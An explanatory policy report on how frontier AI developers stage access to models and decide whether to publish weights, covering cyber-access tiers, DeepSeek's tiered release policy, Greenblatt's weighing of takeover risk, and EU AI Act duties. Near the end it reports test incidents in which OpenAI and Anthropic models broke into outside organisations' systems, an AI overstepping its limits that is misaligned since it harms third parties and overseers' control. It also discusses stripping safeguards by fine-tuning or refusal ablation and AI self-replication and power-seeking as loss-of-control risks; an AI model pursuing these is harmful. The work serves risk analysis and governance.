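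OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access. The default GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration attack on a published flaw. The version for verified users wrote the attack but wouldn't run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group could use, built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on a local test service.

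OpenAI says that GPT-5.5-Cyber is mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable. OpenAI can therefore watch the small group of users to learn where its safeguards block legitimate work, and it said at the start that it expected to adjust the programme in response to early participants. But OpenAI can learn little from them about a stronger model. Glasswing's partners, by contrast, had abilities that Anthropic did not yet offer the public, so their work could show how those abilities would affect real software.

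### Thinking Machines and Tinker

Thinking Machines proposes widening access to a model in stages. A limited group would first use it through an API, then the public would use it through a monitored API, and eventually the developer would publish the weights. Before publishing them, the developer would offer a fine-tuning service such as Thinking Machines' own Tinker.

Tinker, from Thinking Machines, lets customers do more than upload a file of training examples. They can also choose the loss function, which defines what counts as an error, and write the training loop, the program that decides what happens at each step. Customers can therefore do much of what they could with downloaded weights, but the provider keeps control of the weights. Thinking Machines accepts that this allows worse misuse than an ordinary API does.

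The proposal would give each group the kind of access it needs. Defenders would get early API access to find and patch weaknesses, as in Glasswing. Vetted defenders would be able to fine-tune the model to build their own tools. The company cites the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, who fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers would get white-box access. The public would then have monitored access for a while, so that the company could see what kinds of misuse to expect once it removed the controls.

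A model need not reach the last stage, and the company might hold one back until defences have improved. But it says it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, how to allow for uncertainty, what should halt progress, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans a fuller framework with stop conditions. Without one, a developer in a hurry could treat a few months without incident as sufficient evidence. Inkling was also a weak test of this approach, because testing found it no more dangerous than existing open-weight models.

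### What carries over from one stage to the next

Staged access provides useful evidence only if what the developer learns at one stage still applies at the next. The discovery of a dangerous ability does still apply. If a Glasswing partner shows that a model can break into a browser, anyone with the same weights could get it to do the same. A failure to find an ability is less likely to still apply, because later users may have better tools or may fine-tune the model.

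Good behaviour by early users is weak evidence about later ones. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack. A developer that admitted 1,000 people at random would have a 99% chance of admitting no attackers. A clean record among 1,000 vetted users would therefore be almost no evidence of how well the vetting worked. If the developer then opened the model to 10 million people, it could expect about 100 attackers.

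A public API attracts attackers, and its logs show what they ask for and how they react to a refusal. The developer can use this to improve its classifiers and warn likely targets. But the logs only record what people tried while the safeguards were on, so they can't show what the model could do after someone had fine-tuned it, which the developer most needs to know before publishing weights. For example, gpt-oss could beat experts on a biology test after OpenAI trained it not to refuse, and logs of refused requests wouldn't have revealed this.

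A fine-tuning API comes closer to the conditions of open weights, but if the provider leaves the training data unrestricted, as Casper and colleagues expect, it may help somebody do harm. Safeguards, which Thinking Machines counts among the advantages of a service like Tinker, reduce that risk but also limit what the provider learns about how people would use the weights. The developer's own testers can get better evidence of the worst case by fine-tuning the model adversarially before anyone outside has access.

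Flaws in software such as Firefox that are patched during an early stage of release stay patched, whether an attacker later uses the model through an API or downloads it. This may be the best reason to stage a release that will end in open weights, at least for cybersecurity. The benefit depends on people installing the patches, however, and biology has no equally quick repair.

### Who gets in, and what the delay buys

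Limited access requires someone to choose who gets it. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners by how much damage an attack on them could do, and estimated that for most partners in the June group, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours large organisations over small hospitals, for example. OpenAI wrote in April that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred objective criteria and automated identity checks.

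Anthropic has since moved in that direction. On 6 October it expanded its verification scheme to three tiers and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), independent researchers can apply for the lowest tier with government identification, and the company aims to decide within two days. The middle tier is for organisations that can prove they do authorised attack testing, and each can have up to 75 users. The highest tier allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Published criteria are fairer than a private list, but defenders in other countries still depend partly on the US government for access. When the export controls eased, a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first.

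Large firms may also gain a commercial advantage. Glasswing's partners got free credits and early experience, and some of them sell security products. But their software runs on so many machines that fixing it protects people who never had access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos in the background and return only a particular product, such as a suggested patch, so a customer can't ask the model for an exploit. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. These measures reach more defenders at lower risk, though credits for finding flaws won't help much unless maintainers also get help fixing them.

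A more basic objection is that the delay achieves little. *Staged release* argues that few models are far ahead of what is already available, and that a developer with good tests, safeguards and monitoring would have little need for stages. It accepts that stages matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse, or if the developer's other precautions are weak. Rivals can also end the benefit of a delay by releasing similar models. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* notes that open-weight models tend to catch up within months, and Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

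In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) thought the restriction was justified because the software industry needed time to prepare. Even a few months can be valuable, since serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But Glasswing's slow progress with open-source software suggests that much of the extra time will be wasted unless defenders also have more people to check reports and write patches.

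## When is the evidence good enough to publish weights?

A developer considering whether to publish a model's weights may already have fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, measured how much effort it takes to undo the built-in protections, and observed how people use the model through an API. The developer still needs a rule for deciding whether the resulting test scores and incident reports justify publishing the weights. Developers and researchers have proposed three such rules, which can lead to different decisions about the same model.

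### Three rules and one model

Under a marginal-risk rule, a developer publishes the weights if doing so would add little to the risk from models and tools that people can already get. Under a fixed-threshold rule, it keeps the weights private once the model passes a set level of dangerous capability, whatever else is available. Under a tiered rule, it has to meet more conditions for more capable models.

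Suppose a model scores 62 on a biology test after adversarial fine-tuning. The best downloadable model scores 60 after the same treatment, the best closed model scores 75, and the developer has set its danger threshold at 50. The marginal-risk rule would allow the developer to publish the weights because the model scores only two points higher than one people can already download. The fixed threshold would prevent publication because 62 is above 50. A tiered rule would require further analysis and approval before publication.

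Thinking Machines applied the marginal-risk rule to Inkling. Besides test scores, it considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, how easily it can be customised or how accessible it is could make harmful abilities easier to use. The company expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier. OpenAI applied both a marginal-risk test to gpt-oss, by comparing it with open-weight rivals, and a fixed test, by comparing it with OpenAI's own "High" threshold. The model stayed below the threshold and was only slightly ahead of its rivals, so OpenAI did not have to choose between the two rules.

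A fixed threshold doesn't change when rivals release stronger models. Bowen and colleagues recommend one such threshold, keeping weights private whenever testers find a dangerous capability. But each company sets its own threshold. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged a potentially high weapons risk in Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek released an updated R1 as a free download that did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4. Even so, Anthropic's caution didn't stop DeepSeek from publishing a model of similar general ability.

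### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published a tiered rule on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risk. The company says it remains committed to open weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it evaluates downloadable models separately from those it serves through its website and API, so approving a model for the API doesn't approve its weights for release.

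The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model, and it includes self-replication, self-improvement and seeking power (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). In each domain, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Safeguards on DeepSeek's servers don't count for open weights, so the evaluators test every open-weight candidate without them.

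They then place the model in one of three tiers in each domain, by comparing it with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models:

| Tier | The model's level in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
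| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

A model's overall ranking doesn't affect its tier. If a model is mediocre at most things but as good as the best closed models at hacking, the L3 conditions apply.

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that the company took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework has five kinds of red line across the four domains. It defines each by the setting where people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible, so a red line is closer to a threat scenario than to a test score. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*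 (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the teams that evaluate a model must be independent of those that manage its release. This separation is useful, but every regular member of the committee works for a company that may gain from publishing. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with business.

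### What DeepSeek leaves to judgement

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, so two careful evaluators could put the same model in different tiers. The tiers can also be very narrow. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Artificial Analysis gave it an overall score of 55, compared with 58 for the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close before. If the gap in a domain were that small, L2 would cover only three points, and ordinary variation between test runs could move a model into L1 or L3.

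The safety margin depends even more on judgement. DeepSeek has to record it internally but, according to ChinaTechNews, doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis. A model card will summarise the test results and the reasons for the release, but an outsider may be unable to tell a wide margin from a token one. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists quantifying the margin among the problems the whole industry has yet to solve.

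A model can also move to a lower tier without changing. One that matches today's best closed model is in L3. It drops to L2 if a better closed model comes out next month, and to L1 once somebody publishes stronger weights. The drop from L3 to L2 seems hard to justify, because a closed model behind its provider's filters gives attackers much less than a downloadable one would.

The policy's status is unclear. 观察者网 found that the document was on DeepSeek's transparency page on 3 December but gone on 4 December, though users had saved copies. ChinaTechNews described the policy on 5 December without mentioning the removal. DeepSeek may have dropped the policy, or may be revising the text or moving the file. Unless the company restores or confirms it, outsiders shouldn't treat it as a commitment.

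### How small additions build up

The marginal-risk rule has a weakness that no single release reveals. Suppose each developer may exceed the best open-weight model by 5% on some measure of danger. After ten such releases, the level is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times where it started. The risk has risen by 63%, although no developer added more than 5% to what was already there.

A 5% better score can also mean much more than 5% extra harm. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and the best open-weight model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the attack in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of attempts. A model that is 5% more reliable, at 94.5% per step, completes it in 0.945²⁰, or about 32%, of attempts.

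Developers can limit this build-up by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model on a chosen date. DeepSeek's policy partly does this. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates include both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. The policy's tiers also help. An L1 model is weaker than one already public, so it can't raise the highest level available in that domain. Any model that does raise it falls into L2 or L3, where DeepSeek has to compare the remaining risk with a red line.

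A lower price can add risk even when capability doesn't rise, and a developer that compares only scores would miss this. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, at advertised prices, on cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved. With $1,000, an attacker could run 80 such tasks on Opus 4.5 and about 3,600 on V4-Pro.

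The rule also depends on how well the developer measures the baseline. OpenAI tested gpt-oss's open-weight rivals largely as published, and AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. For a single release, a baseline that is too low makes the rule more cautious, but it also understates the risk that published models already pose. Once somebody tests those models properly, the baseline rises, and the next developer can publish a model that poses as much risk as the new baseline, although nobody has judged that level of risk acceptable.

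A baseline that is too high is more dangerous, because it makes a new model look harmless. A developer might count a closed model as "already available" even though its provider's filters block most dangerous uses, or use a reference model whose own safety is in doubt. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had placed below "High". But safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), put the chance that o3 would exceed OpenAI's threshold for weapons risk, if testers brought out its full ability, at perhaps 35%.

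### If an equal model is already public

Supporters of the marginal-risk rule reply that withholding a model achieves little when people can download one just as good. Thinking Machines made this argument for Inkling, saying that models at least as strong in the dangerous domains were already downloadable and that defenders already had to deal with them. An attacker who couldn't get Inkling would have used one of the others, so withholding it would have deprived the company and its customers of the benefits of publication without making anyone much safer.

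That is a good argument when the two models are interchangeable for an attacker. They have to be about equally capable in the relevant domain after fine-tuning, and about as cheap and easy to run. A general benchmark can't establish this.

The argument also can't justify the first release at a new level of capability. Suppose five companies have equally capable models and none has published its weights. None can point to an equal model that people can already download. Once one company publishes, each of the other four can correctly argue that its own release adds little risk. The first release therefore matters most and should get the closest scrutiny under the marginal-risk rule. A developer considering that release may be tempted to argue that a rival would soon have published anyway, and whether that is a reasonable excuse depends on how soon.

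### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap as the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days until an open-weight model matched a closed model's score on general benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, and AISI tested models on cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the research group METR on the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete in half its attempts. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, compared models on 17 benchmarks.

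| Source | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General benchmarks, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |
| Epoch AI | Combined index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4 months on narrow tasks, just under 7 on simulated network attacks |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |

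Mozilla's figure shows how a difference in ability becomes a delay. The best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could, and the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months:

gap = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

The open-weight models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, they would catch up in about eleven months, but such trends rarely stay steady for long.

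Whether a benchmark is public or private matters for a release decision, because developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or because the questions leak into their data, and a model may then look closer to the frontier than it is. Tests of general ability can also hide that a model is further behind in a dangerous domain. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, to be the strongest open-weight model at offensive cybersecurity but well behind the leading American models. Grading each domain separately, as in DeepSeek's policy, would reveal such a gap.

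In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025. It warns that this narrowing doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### What a few months are worth

The gap between the best closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to find and fix flaws using the closed models before anyone can download an equally capable model and strip its safeguards. If the gap is four months, a developer that publishes weights equal to the best closed model removes about four months of that time, while one that publishes weights only slightly better than the best open-weight model removes a few weeks at most.

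Four months is enough to fix a serious flaw in well-maintained software, but open-source projects as a whole need longer. They are known to have patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

Writing the patch may not be enough either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six Firefox releases by working backwards from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Attackers with such a model can learn from a patch before users install it, so defenders gain the most from a delay if they also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

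In biology, a delay helps only if someone uses it to build defences such as better screening of DNA orders, which could take years. If DeepSeek alone withholds a model, the delay may last only months before a rival publishes an equal one. It could last much longer if all the leading open-weight developers applied similar tiers, because the strongest open-weight model would then improve only through releases that had passed a red-line analysis. Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks because of the risk from publishing weights, according to 观察者网.

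### What openness is worth

Withholding weights has drawbacks that a good rule has to take into account. It makes some safety research harder. AISI uses open weights to study how models work internally, and outside researchers can't freely fine-tune a closed model or get a version without refusals unless its developer agrees. Defenders also build tools from open models. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of classifiers that check content against a written policy.

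Other benefits come from local control. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

Openness also spreads power. Thinking Machines warns that without strong open models, expertise in training and running AI could end up in only a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. DeepSeek says that local models reduce dependence on any single provider.

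Nobody has measured the total benefit of open-weight models well. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but concede that studies of open-weight AI are scarce. Open-source software is an imperfect comparison because most of it can't help anyone make a weapon.

Not all of these benefits require the most capable models. A cassava model small enough for a phone would pass any of the three rules. But safety researchers need the most capable models because findings about weak models may not hold for strong ones, and some businesses want the best model they can run privately. A rule that restricts only frontier models would preserve many of the benefits of openness, but it would affect these two groups most.

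Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues against an American ban on open-weight models for competitive reasons. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, and people around the world would keep using them. Hedlin wants the US government to promise to pay American developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety criteria. He also thinks the US and China could agree on common standards more easily if both had such models, because their commitments would then be comparable.

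A ban in one country would leave existing Chinese models in circulation. But Hedlin's proposal depends on American researchers developing safeguards that users can't easily remove, and none of the protections tested so far has withstood a determined attacker. If that research fails, the payments would mainly produce more capable models that anyone can alter. The safety criteria would then have to limit what the models can do.

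### Greenblatt's weighing of lives

Most arguments about open weights list benefits and risks without comparing their size. Greenblatt attempted the comparison in mid-2025 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had that ability.

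Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought the models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths, so the total also depends on how far the increase exceeds 0.1% and on pandemics worse than COVID-19. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people would attempt bioterrorism. One commenter calculated that 100,000 deaths would add about 4% to the average yearly toll of epidemics since 1900.

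Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million and estimated the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% for their ordinary benefits to offset that damage, and he doubted they would. If these were the only factors, he would consider publication harmful.

Greenblatt nevertheless thought the benefits probably outweighed the harm, because open publication could reduce a much larger risk. He put the chance that AI systems take over from humans at about 30%, and the expected share of people killed by takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%. With 8 billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open publication would therefore save as many lives as it took if it reduced those deaths by one part in 16,000. He expected it to help by letting outside safety researchers study and alter models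 freely, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

The comparison explains why somebody very worried about AI might still accept open weights, but it is a weak basis for a release decision. Nobody can measure a reduction of one part in 16,000 in the risk of takeover, or even be sure that open weights reduce the risk. Open weights also help outside researchers make AI more capable, which Greenblatt counts as probably harmful. Anyone who thinks takeover is unlikely, or expects governments and companies to handle the risk well, should draw the opposite conclusion from his figures.

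Greenblatt doesn't campaign for publishing such models, and he says a company that did so without an impartial body's approval would be taking "a unilateral and aggressive action". But he thinks people concerned mainly with takeover shouldn't campaign against publishing them. He wants these people to hold companies to their announced thresholds and to object when a company weakens one without publicly explaining why.

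He also names conditions that would change his mind. Publication would probably be harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, copy themselves and survive without human help, or greatly accelerate research on new biological weapons. The conditions about AI research and self-replication resemble DeepSeek's loss-of-control domain, and they matter more now than when he wrote, because models do much more of the work of AI research. The benefits of publication would also shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

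The number of deaths a developer is responsible for also depends on timing. At 100,000 expected deaths a year, a developer that published a dangerous model four months before an equal one would have appeared would be responsible for about 33,000 deaths, while one that published a day after its rival would add very few. Greenblatt thinks that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and that strict screening of DNA orders and customers could remove most of it at this level of capability. Both would cost far less than the damage he estimates, so a developer that plans to publish such a model has little excuse for not filtering the data.

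### Between a download and no access

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a different set of tiers in July 2025, under which a developer could open a model further by demonstrating its safety. Most models would remain free to download. For a frontier model that passed a safety threshold but was valuable to science, the developer could let only verified researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights.

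This adds options that DeepSeek's policy mostly lacks. DeepSeek considers a staged release for L2 models, but the last stage is still a public download. With verified access, a developer could keep some of the research benefit of a model it judged too dangerous to publish. The comparison with UK Biobank is limited, though, because a single approved researcher who leaks a model's weights makes them available to everyone, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA showed. A sandbox is therefore safer for a model past a serious threshold, even if it makes some experiments impossible.

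The two approaches also differ over who sets the limits. DeepSeek's staff choose the reference models and judge the safety margin. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They suggest the institutes could also work with intelligence agencies, test models using classified information, and publish guidance that doesn't reveal it. International standards bodies could eventually formalise the rules, but they work too slowly for the current pace of AI.

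Public institutes would be better placed than a developer to refuse a commercially attractive release. But they would need early access to models and enough staff to test them, and their priorities vary. Singapore's, for example, has concentrated more on particular applications than on frontier models. Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds for others to set, so a developer can't yet use their proposal to determine whether a given model qualifies.

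They also ask whether some models will eventually be too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think withholding such models could be the safest course, especially if governments, safety institutes and technical experts in several countries agreed on it. Better tracing and watermarking of weights might later let a developer open such a model further, but current techniques are too easy to get around.

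## What do laws require of each release method?

Governments have mostly let developers write their own release rules, but a few now require developers to look for serious risks and show how they have reduced those risks. The European Union (EU) has the most detailed requirements, which apply to both API and open-weight models. California and New York mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, while China's rules mainly cover services offered to the public.

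### Which models the EU covers

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below this threshold.

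A common formula gives a rough estimate of the computation C used in training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the 10²⁵ threshold. DeepSeek's V3 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 was one of the best open-weight models of its time. An efficiently trained model can therefore fall outside the presumption, and the Commission would have to notice it and designate it.

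According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Early notice is especially useful for open weights because, according to recital 112 of the Act, compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

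The Act exempts many open-source developers from keeping technical documentation for regulators and preparing information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must allow free use, modification and distribution, and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. But the European Commission's *Article 53* states: "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." The exemption also doesn't cover safety testing, which a separate article requires only for systemic-risk models, with no exception for open source.

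Developers of these models have to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce any systemic risks. They also have to report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the Code of Practice requires before release

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. If their models qualify, these companies have the same legal duties as the signatories but must persuade the Commission that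 they have found another adequate way to meet them.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety duties in detail. Signatories must explore a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. They must then compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited". This resembles the double reporting that Bowen and colleagues want, except that the results go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Signatories must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets the AI Office check how they scored the answers.

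An open-weight developer can do all of this because it fully controls the model until it publishes the weights. Its testing should include adversarial fine-tuning.

The duty to have adequate safeguards is much harder to meet. The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take into account "the model's release and distribution strategy". Samwald and colleagues list possible measures that an open-weight developer can take, including filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and holding the weights back at first. But no protection added through training has yet withstood a determined attacker, so a developer whose model has a dangerous capability would struggle to meet this requirement. A developer with a weak model could argue that it needs few safeguards.

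Signatories must also define measurable tiers of risk and decide, with a safety margin, whether the model's risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that the testers failed to bring out and for people bypassing the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer may not release the model. The developer makes this judgement itself and doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release.

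According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code also requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless they can't appoint a qualified one or their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Open-weight developers can arrange outside testing before release, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling.

Signatories have to protect a model against theft only until they publish its weights or securely delete them, and they don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This is sensible, because nobody needs to steal a model that is freely available. But before publication, an open-weight developer needs this protection as much as any other developer, because a thief could release the model before testing is finished.

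### Monitoring, incidents and recall

After release, signatories have to keep gathering information about what the model can do and how people use it. Open-weight developers have no logs to examine, so they have to rely on other methods. Samwald and colleagues suggest options such as bug bounties, reporting channels, and searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums. Open-weight developers can formally meet the duty this way, but they will know much less about misuse than API developers.

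Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Publishing the weights gives evaluators the first and usually the second. An open-weight developer would have to share a helpful-only version privately, because publishing it would save attackers the work of removing the refusals. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

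According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must report incidents quickly, for example within two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure, and must keep the reports for at least five years. An open-weight developer can report only the incidents it hears about and may be unable to work out what happened.

Open-weight developers most clearly lack control when a model must be recalled. Under the Code, a signatory whose model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. An API provider can comply, but an open-weight developer can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

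The Act also leaves out most people who alter a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Refusal ablation needs no training, so a person who uploads an "abliterated" copy has none of these duties. The rule spares thousands of harmless developers from paperwork, but it makes the original developer's pre-release testing more important.

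### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can avoid some of the Code's duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For the risk in question, it doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators or give them access after release. It may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety documents. It still has to do its own assessment of the model and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

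The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about its design and safeguards to compare the new model with it. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. It must also have no known differences in design, abilities or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

This test is stricter than the marginal-risk rule that some developers use. A developer can't qualify by pointing to an equally capable model that anyone can download, unless that model has passed an assessment. On a fair reading, a developer also can't justify publishing a model's weights by comparing them with the version it already serves through an API. The two versions would score the same, but the API version may be safe only because of its filters.

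The Code's exemption from protecting weights against theft is looser because it applies whenever a more capable model is publicly available, even if that model is unsafe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. If those aren't enough, it can demand information or access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any developer with turnover below €500 million, which could include a small company that releases open weights.

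*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have when it evaluates a model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Outside experts can do the evaluation, but the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

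For open weights, the Commission's most important power may be to order interim measures. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of an infringement, before opening formal proceedings. Such an order would be effective against an open-weight model only if it came before publication. Because the developer need not wait for approval, the Commission would have to learn of the danger beforehand, from the developer's early notification or another source.

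The first known inquiries concern the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

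Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But developers of systemic-risk models must assess risks from development as well as from sale and use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

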